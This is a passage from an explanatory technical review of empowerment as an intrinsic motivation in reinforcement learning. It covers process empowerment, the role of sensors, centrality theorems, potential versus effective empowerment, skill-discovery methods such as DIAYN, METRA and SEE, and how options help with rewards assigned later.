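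max over policies of I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A | s)

It measures how much the actions and the intermediate states together reveal about the final state. An extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes it by improving the policy for each step in turn.

In the first world, a three-step bridge over water connects a narrow strip on the left to a large open area on the right. Falling in is fatal, and a dead agent has zero empowerment. At each step, wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because many fixed plans end in the water, and rises again only past the middle. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest score therefore stays on the left. Process empowerment rises all the way across, so an agent that followed it in the same way would cross. Without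 wind, the two measures are equal. As the wind gets stronger, both fall and the gap between them grows.

The experiments in the other two worlds test whether empowerment can make an existing controller more robust. The agent has a position and a velocity, and its actions change only the velocity. At each step, unless noise interferes, the agent takes either the existing controller's action or the action that most increases its empowerment, with a fixed probability for each.

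In the hallway, the controller simply heads right, so an agent starting in the middle row would get stuck in a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Adding either open-loop or process empowerment steers the agent around the obstacle when there is no noise. When noise replaces 20 percent or more of the moves, open-loop empowerment stops working, but process empowerment still gets the agent past. On a circular racetrack, the controller pushes the agent off the track at certain cells. Both measures can compensate for this without noise, but at 25 percent noise the open-loop version fails almost completely.

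These results go against the 2013 expectation that feedback would rarely matter, which Salge and Polani had shared. Tiomkin and colleagues say open-loop empowerment succeeded in earlier studies because noise in those worlds degraded the agent's control gradually and seldom led to an irreversible accident.

However, Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment includes the influence of noise the agent observes along the way, so it is not a pure measure of control. In a Markov decision process, the formula reduces to the entropy of the final state minus the randomness of only the last step, so randomness from earlier steps can raise the score.

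In an extreme case, wind moves an agent on an open grid to one of the four neighbouring cells at random, twice in a row, whatever the agent does. The agent's final position has an entropy of three bits. The last gust accounts for two of them, so process empowerment is one bit even though the agent has no control. Directed information and the mutual information between the choice of skill and the final state are both zero.

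Part of the gap between the two measures on the bridge could therefore come from counting the wind as the agent's influence. This objection applies less to the hallway and racetrack results, because they show how agents behave when they follow the score. Those results are good evidence that process empowerment is a useful guide in dangerous places, but they don't establish that it measures how much of the future an agent can choose.

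Tiomkin and colleagues describe a stricter version that would ignore the information in the intermediate states while still letting the agent react to them. They kept the looser version because it suits the Blahut–Arimoto method, and they had no algorithm as convenient for the stricter one. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Even the basic open-loop calculation grows exponentially with the horizon, and a policy that reacts needs an action for every history it might encounter, though the updates for different steps can run in parallel.

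### Counting only what the agent can sense

Empowerment counts sensed states, so changing only the sensors can change it. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an agent and a box on an infinite grid. The agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, and it can push the box by walking into it.

If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the base-2 logarithm of the 61 positions it can reach. The box makes no difference because it never stops the agent. If the agent also senses where the box is, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. The agent could already produce all of these combinations, but it couldn't tell them apart without sensing the box. When the box is fixed in place, empowerment ranges from 5.86 to 5.93 bits whether or not the agent senses the box.

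A coarser sensor can never raise the score. Its reading can be worked out from the finer sensor's reading, so it can't contain more information about the agent's actions, whatever their probabilities. But coarsening can change which situation scores higher. Of the two panels in the first section, the one with 128 coloured lamps scores higher for an agent with colour vision. If an agent sees only brightness and all the lamps look the same to it, the lamp panel scores zero bits and the food panel scores one.

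Sensors that record too much can make the comparison useless. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Every action sequence then leads to a different sensed state, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the agent is. In the 5-by-5 room with a two-step horizon, such an agent would have 4.64 bits both at the centre and in a corner, although it can reach 13 cells from the centre and six from the corner. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who had to work through limited human avatars to interact meaningfully with the world.

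The best sensor depends on where the agent is. Salge and colleagues describe simulations that evolved sensors to maximise empowerment in a field where a marker substance thins out with distance from a central point, with a small penalty for each extra sensor. Agents that started near the centre evolved sensors that located it in two dimensions, while those that started far away evolved sensors that showed only its direction.

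Empowerment also depends on what an agent knows about its starting point, as the toggle lamp showed. Salge and colleagues cite Capdepuy's proof that average empowerment is at least as high when the agent knows the exact state of the world as when it knows only roughly what situation it is in, and at least as high with that rough knowledge as with none.

### Is an option any use if the agent can't see it?

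Researchers who developed empowerment treat its dependence on sensors as a strength. Klyubin and colleagues wrote in 2008 of options "available and visible to the organism", and Salge and colleagues argue that an agent must sense its control to reproduce it. On this view, an option is of no use to an agent that can't observe its effects, because the agent can't learn to use it, notice a mistake or tell success from failure.

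The argument is plausible for options whose value lies in what the agent will later experience. If an unseen box blocks a corridor that the agent needs, a sensor for the agent's own position is enough to register that it can't get through, and a longer horizon can include that failed attempt.

But people also care about things they will never observe. Someone writing a will can decide who inherits a house, and the choice matters to them even though they won't see the result. They have no empowerment over the inheritance if it is measured by what they will later perceive, yet it would be strange to conclude that they have no power over who gets the house.

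The claim about learning also fits poorly with the rest of the definition. Empowerment is calculated as if the agent knew what every button does, even one it would never find, so it is inconsistent to exclude an option because the agent would have had no way to learn about it. An agent can also know the effect of an action without sensing it, for example because someone told it.

Sensed empowerment can be a badly wrong measure of which states an agent can reach. Suppose an agent in the 5-by-5 room senses only which row it is in. At a horizon of eight steps, its sensed empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, although it can plan a route that is certain to reach any of the 25 cells. Here the sensor changes the score but not what the agent can reach. In a noisy world, poor sensors can also reduce what the agent can reach, as they do for an agent that can't see the lamp before it decides whether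 to press. To capture only this loss of reach, one could let the agent choose its actions using its own sensors but judge the outcome by the full state of the world.

Tiomkin and colleagues note that many studies assume the sensors show everything. The researcher still has to decide what belongs in the state. If a model of the box world leaves out the box's position, the highest score falls from 7.79 to 5.93 bits, just as it does when the agent can't see the box.

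## Are the most empowered states the ones with the best access to the rest?

Since the first papers in 2005, researchers have suspected that the most empowered states are central ones, from which an agent can quickly reach the rest of its world. Maps of mazes and simulations of balancing poles supported the idea. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment measures a kind of centrality, though not always one visible on a map.

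### Mazes and networks

In the first test, Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's empowerment in the 10 by 10 maze with its average shortest distance to all the other cells. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent could reach about 23 cells from the worst starting points and 85 from the best. Cells with more empowerment tended to have shorter average distances, but the relation was rough. Klyubin and colleagues also warned that the two measures would diverge if a predator entered the maze. Unlike a map of distances, empowerment can take the danger into account, because a dead agent has no empowerment.

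Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, repeated the comparison in much larger worlds. They used closeness centrality, a standard measure from network analysis, which is one divided by the sum of the shortest distances from a node to all the others. Their first world was the grid with the pushable box. Each node was a combination of agent and box positions, and letting the agent try every sequence of 30 moves gave 419,121 nodes. The second world was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, where a few nodes have very many links and most have few.

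Empowerment rose with closeness in both worlds, although Anthony and colleagues show this only in scatter plots and report no correlation coefficients. The relation depended on the horizon. In the box world, with horizons of three, five and seven steps, all positions from which the agent couldn't reach the box within the horizon had the same empowerment, despite differing in closeness. In the second network, a few steps lead almost anywhere, so nearly all nodes had the same empowerment at the longer horizons. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it only until differences appear.

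A correlation is unsurprising here, because in a deterministic world both measures come from the same distances. Suppose that a world has N states, that the agent can always stay put, and that Cₙ is the number of states within n steps of s. A state at distance d is out of range at exactly d horizons, from zero to d − 1, so

sum of distances from s = Σₙ (N − Cₙ)

Closeness combines the counts of reachable states at all horizons, while empowerment is the logarithm of the count at one horizon. The two measures can therefore rank states differently if that horizon is unrepresentative of the others.

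For example, suppose a corridor of 20 rooms leads to a lobby with seven dead-end offices. After one step, an agent that starts in the lobby can be in any of nine places, while one that starts in the sixth room from the lobby can be in only three. But the sixth room is closer to everywhere else on average, at 6.5 steps compared with 8.0 from the lobby. Within seven steps, an agent can reach 21 places from the sixth room and only 15 from the lobby. An agent that doesn't know where it will have to go should therefore wait in the corridor to minimise its expected journey, but an agent maximising one-step empowerment would wait in the lobby.

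### Balancing without a goal

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on control problems with continuous positions and speeds. At each step, the agent moved to whichever next state had the most empowerment. It knew the dynamics but had no reward or description of a goal.

| Task | Actions | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Five strengths of torque at the pivot | 3 steps | Swung up and stayed balanced |
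| Bicycle | Shifting weight, turning the handlebar or neither | 3 steps | Stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions |
| Acrobot, a two-part gymnast with a motor only at the hips | Two torques and a balancing action | 5 steps | Swung up into a handstand and held it |

The pendulum's motor has only about half the strength needed to lift the pole directly, so the agent had to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy. Jung and colleagues also used dynamic programming to compute the best behaviour for the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible and keeping it there. The two methods produced nearly the same movement.

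The acrobot is weaker evidence because its designers supplied much of its ability to stay in a handstand. Empowerment guided it up to that position, but its third action was a ready-made balancing controller that works only very close to the handstand.

In a further experiment with the pendulum, the agent had to learn the dynamics as it went, and it settled into its final behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given the goal explicitly, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how fine a grid it used to divide the possible states, and then did somewhat better at the task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because the empowerment agent used a statistical model that generalises from a few observations, while RMAX treated each grid cell separately and also had to discover where the reward was.

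Upright balance is at least loosely a central position. From the top, a small push in either direction soon leads to very different angles and speeds, whereas the weak motor can move a hanging pole only slightly in the same time. But upright balance isn't always the state with the most empowerment. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues studied a pole on a cart, with a horizon of ten steps and two possible pushes. A pole that leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had about 0.07 bit more empowerment than one standing upright at rest. The agent couldn't reach those leaning states by its own actions, and it balanced the pole when it followed empowerment step by step.

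Later researchers came to expect this behaviour. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2021) calls stabilisation at an unstable equilibrium the "essential property" of empowerment, one that any plausible estimate should have.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks suit the measure, because in each one the aim is to stay "alive" and failure means losing control. A fallen bicycle, for example, has zero empowerment. If the task were to hold a pole at a slant, an agent that maximises empowerment would still prefer the upright position. The experiments show that maximising empowerment leads an agent to natural balance points, but they don't establish a general link between empowerment and access to other states.

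### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues replaced these correlations with a proof that also holds in noisy worlds. They extended a result that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for skills with the same initial conditions.

Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows a policy until the random clock from the previous section stops. The policy's discounted state occupancy is the probability of finding the agent in each state at that moment. It is also the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later steps weighted less.

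In a world with three states, an occupancy consists of three numbers that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state. If the agent can achieve two points, it can also achieve every point on the line between them, for example by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between the policies that produce them. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Each starting state has its own polytope, because how soon the agent can reach each state depends on where it starts.

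The theorem measures the size of this polytope with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation drawn from p gives for p over q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if something that can happen under p is impossible under q. Swapping p and q usually changes the value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

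Ji and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 states that

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q)

where P(s) is the polytope for starting state s. To calculate the right-hand side, pick a distribution q and find the achievable occupancy that diverges most from it. Then move q to make this largest divergence as small as possible. The result is the radius of the smallest ball that covers the polytope, and it equals the empowerment of s.

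The proof starts from the fact that the mutual information between the agent's skill and its later state is an average divergence. It is how far each skill's occupancy lies from m, the average occupancy over all the skills. If we measure from some other distribution q instead, the average divergence becomes

I + D(m‖q)

where I is the mutual information. This is never less than I, so at least one skill lies at a divergence of I or more from q, wherever q is. The radius therefore can't be smaller than the empowerment.

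The ball's radius can't be larger than the empowerment either. If some achievable occupancy lay further from m than the empowerment, the agent could raise the mutual information by sometimes using the policy that produces it, so its skills wouldn't have been the best ones. So m is the centre of the ball, and all the skills in the best set lie on its surface, at corners of the polytope.

In the earlier example of an easy and a hard outcome, with the state read at a fixed step, one action always gives the easy outcome and the other gives each outcome half the time. The achievable distributions lie on the line between (1, 0) and (½, ½). The ends diverge from the ordinary midpoint, (¾, ¼), by different amounts, 0.415 and 0.208 bit. The centre, from which both ends diverge equally, is (⅘, ⅕). That divergence, 0.322 bit, is the empowerment calculated earlier, and the centre is how often the two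 outcomes occur when the agent uses its best mixture of actions.

Some corners of the polytope may lie inside the ball. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with three states where the best set contains only two distinct skills, however many the agent is allowed to learn. An agent's empowerment therefore may not increase when it gains a new way of distributing its time among states.

### In what sense central?

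Ji and colleagues conclude that states with high empowerment are central in "information geometry". Their theorem is that these states have a large ball of achievable futures around a centre m, which is an average occupancy, not the state where the agent is standing. This centre can differ between starting states. The underlying identity holds for channels in general, so it applies to a telephone line as well as to a maze. Calling the state with the largest ball "central" is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't mean that the state is close to all the others or even that the agent can reach them from there.

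A platform with eight one-way doors illustrates the difference. An agent on the platform has to choose a door at once, and then stays in the room behind it forever. The only way to the platform is a one-way corridor, which takes five moves from its start. Counting the place where it begins, the agent can visit 14 places from the start of the corridor but only nine from the platform, all of them among those 14.

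The platform has more empowerment than the start of the corridor, even though an agent on the platform can never return to the corridor. Going through a door from the platform takes one move, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has a 0.9 probability of going through a door before the clock stops. Its room then provides three bits of information about its choice, which gives the platform a score of 0.9 × 3, or 2.70 bits. From the start of the corridor, going through a door takes six moves, so the score is 0.9⁶ × 3, or 1.59 bits. The platform scores higher because the agent's possible futures become distinguishable sooner.

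### What an agent saves by committing to a skill

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment in terms of waiting times. Suppose the agent runs a skill from s until the random clock stops, notes where it is, and returns to s to try again. Each attempt is a rollout. If a rollout ends in a particular state with probability p, the agent needs 1/p rollouts on average to end there for the first time.

The agent can pick a new skill at random before each rollout, or commit to one skill and repeat it. Lemma 4.2 says that empowerment is the largest expected saving from committing:

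E(s) = max over skills of the average of [log₂ T(s′) − log₂ T(s′ | z)]

Here T(s′) is the average number of rollouts until one ends in state s′ if the agent picks skills at random, and T(s′ | z) is the average if it always uses skill z. The result holds because the difference between the logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and averaging it gives the mutual information.

At the platform, an agent that picks doors at random needs about 8.9 rollouts to finish in a particular room, and one that always picks the right door needs about 1.1. That is one-eighth as many, a reduction of three bits. In one case in ten, time runs out before the agent leaves and there is no reduction, so the average is again 2.70 bits.

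This "time" is a number of attempts, and a rollout counts as one attempt whether it lasts two steps or two hundred. The logarithm makes only proportional savings count, so going from 800 attempts to 100 is worth as much as going from 8 to 1. The average covers only the states where the skills end up, weighted by how often they end up there, so it doesn't measure how long the agent would take to reach a state that someone else picked.

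An agent often can't return to the start each time, so Ji and colleagues also define a variant in which it picks a new skill and continues from wherever it is when the time runs out. The quantity now measures how much the first skill affects the whole sequence. It equals the average reduction in "temporal distance", which measures how hard it is to get from one state to another and also works in continuous spaces.

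The lemma's equation holds for every state and has nothing specific to bottleneck states, such as doorways. The evidence that these states have high empowerment, as stated in the lemma's title, comes from experiments.

### Doorways and a key

Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in three small grid worlds. Even in a 5-by-5 room with five actions, the polytope can have 5²⁵ corners, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, so they used a sample. For each starting cell, they generated 500 random reward functions and found an optimal policy for each, since such policies lie at corners. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best mixture of these corners. Missing some corners can only lower the result, so their values are lower bounds.

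In the 5-by-5 room, with a discount factor of 0.95, the centre had the most empowerment. An agent that received each state's empowerment as a reward learned to walk there. The centre has an advantage because the random clock, which stops after 19 steps on average, often stops much sooner. With a fixed horizon of eight steps or more, every cell in this room would have the same empowerment.

The second experiment added walls to an 8-by-8 grid, leaving one narrow opening between the two sides. Ji and colleagues tried placing the opening in the middle and in a corner. They also compared discount factors of 0.5, for which the clock stops after one step on average, and 0.95, for which it stops after 19.

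| Position of the opening | Highest empowerment at 0.5 | Highest empowerment at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | The opening | The opening |
| Corner | The centres of the two sides | The opening |

Over a step or two, an agent in the corner opening has few places to go, and it has more in the middle of either side. Over longer periods, the ability to commit quickly to one side or the other matters more. The variant with continuing rollouts gave a very similar map at the longer timescale.

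This fits an earlier observation by Jung and colleagues, who distinguished central places from "gateways", which open up new parts of the state space. In a simulated taxi world, they found that three-step empowerment rose near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi new ways to affect its surroundings. They expected empowerment to detect a gateway only if it lay within the horizon.

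The third world was a 5-by-5 grid in which a key let the agent enter otherwise closed areas. The agent started without the key at the bottom of a hallway, and the key lay at the top, beyond the centre of the grid. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent trained to seek empowerment picked up the key and then returned to the centre. Being at the centre with the key is a different state from being there without it, and the agent preferred to be there with the key.

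In all three worlds, each action always has the same result in a given state, and the agent can get from any state to any other, even in the key world, where it can put the key back. The differences in empowerment therefore reflect only how soon the agent can reach different states. The experiments on centrality don't include noisy or irreversible worlds, where the theorem adds most to the older method of counting reachable states.

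The worlds are also tiny, and the calculations used the exact transition probabilities. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises this form of empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions.

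## Does an empowerment maximiser keep its options open or use them?

An agent that maximises empowerment in the original sense keeps its options open and may never use them. Many learning algorithms described in terms of empowerment instead train an agent to use its options in as many distinguishable ways as possible, but not to look for a place where it would have more of them. Both are called empowerment because researchers can use mutual information to score either a situation or a way of behaving.

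Capdepuy separated the two in his 2010 thesis. He contrasted empowerment, the most information an agent could send to its own sensors, with the "actual information flow", the amount its real controller sends. Ji and colleagues call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, and define them for skills:

effective: E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s)

potential: E(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

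Here π is a set of skills, Z is a uniformly random label that picks one of them, and S₊ is the agent's state at a random later time. Effective empowerment depends on both the state and the skills, while potential empowerment depends only on the state.

Suppose an agent at the toggle lamp draws one of ten labels, and we look at the lamp one step later. The agent's effective empowerment is zero if every label makes it press the switch, 0.47 bit if only one label does, and one bit if five do. Its potential empowerment is one bit in all three cases.

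Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. One agent climbs to the top, where it has the most routes to choose from, and always stays there. It has high potential empowerment but no effective empowerment, because its later position doesn't depend on any choice. The other agent starts at the top and takes a different route down for each skill. It uses its control, but gives up some of the other routes with every step.

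### Turning the score into behaviour

The simplest way to act on potential empowerment is the greedy rule from the first section, which moves the agent to whichever next state has the most. Ji and colleagues instead give the agent each state's empowerment as a reward at every step, and train it to maximise the discounted sum

E(s₀) + g·E(s₁) + g²·E(s₂) + …

The two rules can take an agent to different places. Suppose an agent in a small room can stay, enter either of two cupboards, or enter a corridor. It has four possible next states, so its one-step empowerment is two bits. In the corridor it can only go back or go on, which gives it one bit. Beyond the corridor is a hall with eight possible next states, including staying, which gives it three bits.

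A greedy agent never enters the corridor, because its empowerment would drop by one bit. An agent that maximises the discounted sum loses one bit for one step and gains one bit at every later step, so it crosses if the discount factor is above one half. At 0.9, the discounted sum is 27.2 bits if it crosses to the hall and 20 bits if it stays in the room. Once in the hall, neither agent has a reason to leave unless it can reach somewhere with higher empowerment.

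### The agent that never commits

If an agent can stay in the state with the highest empowerment, E*, then staying there forever gives it a total discounted reward of E*/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. No other behaviour can give it more, because no single step can give a reward above E*. This holds for every discount factor below 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't give it a reason to leave.

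Suppose the agent on the platform with eight one-way doors can now also wait. With a horizon of one step, its empowerment is 3.17 bits on the platform, where it has nine possible next states, and zero in the room behind each door. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 31.7 bits, while going through a door at once is worth only the initial 3.17. The agent therefore waits and never uses the doors, even though they account for nearly all of its score.

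Capdepuy predicted that an empowerment maximiser would move towards higher empowerment, stop at a highly empowered state, and return if noise pushed it away. He compared this to homeostasis, except that the structure of the world determines which states the agent maintains.

Waiting to maximise empowerment only partly matches the usual advice to keep one's options open. The goalkeeper in the first section stands in the middle so that he can dive either way once he sees the kick. If standing in the middle always had the highest empowerment, a pure maximiser would stay there and let the ball in. Keeping options open makes sense for someone who expects to learn something useful or be given an objective, and who loses little by waiting. The discounted sum of empowerment includes neither the arrival of an objective nor the loss from failing to achieve it.

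The phrase "all else being equal" in the founding paper's title suggests a more modest reading of the heuristic, in which empowerment should guide an agent only while nothing else does. The agent would wait in a good position until it had a task, then switch to that task. The decision to switch has to come from outside the empowerment measure.

A maximiser uses an option if doing so gives it more control later. For example, it will pick up a key, or eat if its model of the world includes starvation. It may also never settle if the world keeps changing. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed 1,000 greedy agents on a 100 by 100 grid. Each agent sensed only how many others were in the 7 by 7 square around it, and moved towards the reading with the most empowerment. The agents formed clusters,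 rings and other patterns. These patterns changed the effects of the agents' actions, and therefore which readings were empowering. Every stable structure eventually gave way to another.

An agent can lose empowerment by using one of its options. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimated potential empowerment along the recorded movements of a four-legged robot, called an ant, in a simulated game of football. The estimate rose as the ant approached the ball, fell sharply when it kicked the ball away, and rose again as it walked back. An agent rewarded for empowerment at every step would therefore have a reason to stand next to the ball and never kick it.

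Garg and colleagues warn that a simple empowerment reward can keep an agent from leaving empowered states. They wanted their agents to explore around such states and then move on to a goal, so they based the bonus on the highest empowerment reached at any point in the episode. An agent can then leave a highly empowered state without reducing its bonus. In tests on nine combinations of task and recorded data, adding the bonus improved the learning algorithm's performance in five and made little difference in the other four. The researchers chose the best bonus size separately for each combination, and their ablations varied the bonus's size but not its form. The results therefore support using empowerment to guide exploration, but they don't isolate the benefit of using the maximum.

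### Learning skills instead

Skill-discovery methods train an agent to behave in distinguishable ways without any external reward. Two early examples are *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), which Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra presented in 2017, and *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. The algorithm draws a label z at random and the agent follows the corresponding skill. A classifier q then tries to work out the label from the outcome, and the agent is rewarded with

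log₂ q(z | outcome) − log₂ p(z)

With eight equally likely labels, the reward is three bits if the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1, two bits if it gives 1/2, and zero if it gives 1/8, which is chance. A perfect classifier would make the average reward equal the mutual information between label and outcome. A worse classifier gives a lower average, so training raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

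A good classifier can tell skills apart by tiny differences, so this approach can give the agent a high score for skills that barely change anything. METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2024) therefore replaced the mutual-information objective. It learns a map φ that places consecutive states at most one unit apart, and rewards the agent for moving across the map in the direction given by z. To score well, the agent has to reach states that are many steps away.

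In 2025, Zheng and colleagues brought this idea back to mutual information in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL is mutual information skill learning). Their method, contrastive successor features, uses a classifier that identifies the skill from a single transition, and keeps METRA's comparison between positions on a learned map. According to Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, METRA's objective for learning the map itself approximates a mutual information. The break with the earlier objective was therefore smaller than it first appeared.

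| Method | What it maximises, exactly or approximately |
|---|---|
| VIC | I(Z; final state, given the starting state) |
| DIAYN | I(Z; states visited) |
| METRA | Average of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with consecutive states at most one unit apart |
| Contrastive successor features | I(Z; S, S′), where S and S′ are consecutive states |

These objectives are forms of effective empowerment or close relatives of it. Training usually starts every episode in or near the same state and improves the skills available from there. If a method maximised the mutual information perfectly, its score would equal the potential empowerment of that starting state. But the algorithm has no separate policy for finding a better starting state. On the hill, an agent that always starts halfway up learns different routes from there. It goes over the summit only if doing so makes its skills easier to tell apart.

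This agent uses its options, but not to achieve anything in particular, because the algorithm picks the label at random during training. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that in skill discovery the label belongs to the agent. It need not correspond to anything a person wants.

Equally likely labels can also lower the score. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard outcome, two equally likely skills give 0.311 bits, while the best mixture gives 0.322. VIC was meant to learn how often to use each skill, but Ji and colleagues note that in practice it used a fixed, uniform distribution over a finite set of labels, as DIAYN did. They prove that drawing the label uniformly from a continuous range avoids the loss. In the example, the agent can assign 40 percent of the range to the uncertain action and 60 percent to the certain one. METRA and contrastive successor features already use continuous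 labels.

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris discuss the link between skill learning and empowerment in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery With Empowerment* (2025). They also say the classifier should learn from the current skills. If it learns mostly from old data, its output reflects how distinguishable the agent's past behaviour was, and the agent may now behave differently.

### Maximising potential empowerment at scale

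In early October 2026, Ji and colleagues noted that there was no scalable method for maximising potential empowerment. That same month, an overlapping group, Ji, Lin and colleagues, introduced one called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). It uses skill learning to estimate how empowered a state is and trains a second policy to reach states with high estimates.

Each training episode has two stages:

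1. The potential policy moves the agent for a fixed number of steps.
2. The algorithm picks a skill at random, and the agent follows it for the rest of the episode.

A classifier learns to identify the skill from pairs of states that may be many steps apart, and its score serves as the skills' reward. SEE estimates a state's empowerment by averaging the expected scores of eight random skills started there. The potential policy receives this estimate as its reward at every step. In theory the estimate is a lower bound, because a particular set of skills can't carry more information than the best set.

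| World | Outcome that counts | What the potential policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a walled arena | All 42 features of the state | Walks to the central region and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| Ant with a ball | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Robot gripper with three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Knock them in different directions |
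| Crafter, a survival game | Contents of the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

The two behaviours seen on the hill also appear in the first three worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues describe the potential policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. In these worlds they also tested two earlier methods for maximising potential empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's variational method and the 2021 method for stabilisation. Neither reliably led the agent to the expected places. They had to write much of the code for both methods themselves because no complete public versions existed.

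A potential policy can involve a lot of activity. In Crafter, the agent gathers wood, builds a crafting table and makes a sword because each gives it more ways to change its inventory later. It also learns to dodge or kill enemies, because it can't control anything once it is dead. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

After a billion steps of training, SEE's agents reached seven to eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier result for exploration without external rewards with the same amount of training. This count measures how well the agent both gains and uses options, because it covers the whole episode, in which the potential policy controls the first 100 steps and a random skill controls the next 900. In the one episode that Ji, Lin and colleagues break down, the potential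 policy collected the wood and made the table and sword. Different skills continued from there and added achievements such as collecting stone, making a pickaxe and building a furnace.

The designers still had to decide what the agent should control. In Crafter they left out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent could gain empowerment over its health by learning to harm itself. In the continuous worlds they added noise to the classifier's inputs so that it couldn't rely on tiny differences. They also trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, because it overfitted when trained only on the states where skills began. This worked better, but it breaks an assumption behind the lower bound.

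Better behaviour and a valid estimate can also conflict. One version of SEE reached more than nine achievements in Crafter, but it left out a term that the estimate needs in order to be a lower bound on empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues preferred the version that adds this term gradually, although it reached fewer achievements.

Even a valid lower bound can mislead the agent, because it depends on the skills the agent has learned so far. A state with many options can get a low estimate because the agent hasn't practised there. This may explain why it helps to train both policies in the same episodes. When Ji, Lin and colleagues trained them separately, the skills from the starting state were still meaningful, but the potential policy no longer reached the centre of the arena and didn't reliably reach the cubes.

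Garg and colleagues estimate potential empowerment without running the agent. Their method uses recorded movements to learn where each of 50 skills would lead, and adjusts the skills to make their outcomes easier to tell apart. In one maze, the estimates were highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. In another, they dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters with random exits, as they should. The true values are too hard to compute in these worlds, so the researchers could judge the estimates only by whether they looked plausible.

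The recordings can also cause the method to miss options. In one set of recordings, the ant nearly always dribbled when it was near the ball. The method includes a penalty that keeps the skills close to the recorded behaviour, and when Garg and colleagues made this penalty too strong, every skill dribbled there. The map then showed much lower empowerment at the ball than around it, although the ant could also have walked away from the ball or kicked it.

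## Do more options help with a reward that is assigned later?

More options help an agent with a later task if any of them might turn out to be the rewarding one and the agent can carry out whichever it picks. Suppose an agent can reliably reach k states, and each state will later get a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Once the agent knows the rewards, it goes to the best state it can reach. Its average reward rises with k:

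| States in reliable reach | Empowerment (bits) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 |

Average reward rises with empowerment, though each extra bit adds a little less than the one before. This relationship can fail if actions are unreliable or if rewards depend on only some of the differences between states.

In 2013, Salge and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which is that seeking empowerment, a motivation that doesn't depend on any task, produces behaviour that helps with a range of tasks. They also hypothesised that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and that evolution tends to increase an organism's empowerment. They considered all three hypotheses unsettled, and warned that such general claims may be testable only when applied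 to a particular scenario.

The hypothesis can't hold for every task, because a goal state may have low empowerment, like the charger in the corner of the 5-by-5 room, so it has to be a claim about many possible tasks taken together. Salge and colleagues left open the question of which situations are ones where maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later.

### A guarantee for rewards that favour no state

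Ji and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for worlds with finitely many states. An agent in state s has a set of skills. It learns the reward function and then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The reward prior draws each state's reward independently from the same normal distribution, with mean zero and variance N, where N is the number of states.

Let J(s) be the expected reward of the best skill, averaged over all reward functions. Theorem 4.3 states that

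J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / 2.02

with the mutual information measured in nats. For bits, the divisor is about 2.9. The expected reward is the reward at the state where the random clock stops, which equals the discounted return multiplied by 1 − g. The inequality holds for any set of skills, so with the best set, the mutual information on the right is the empowerment of s.

An agent that picked its skill before learning the rewards would get zero on average, because every state's reward has mean zero. J(s) therefore measures how much the agent gains by choosing after it learns the rewards.

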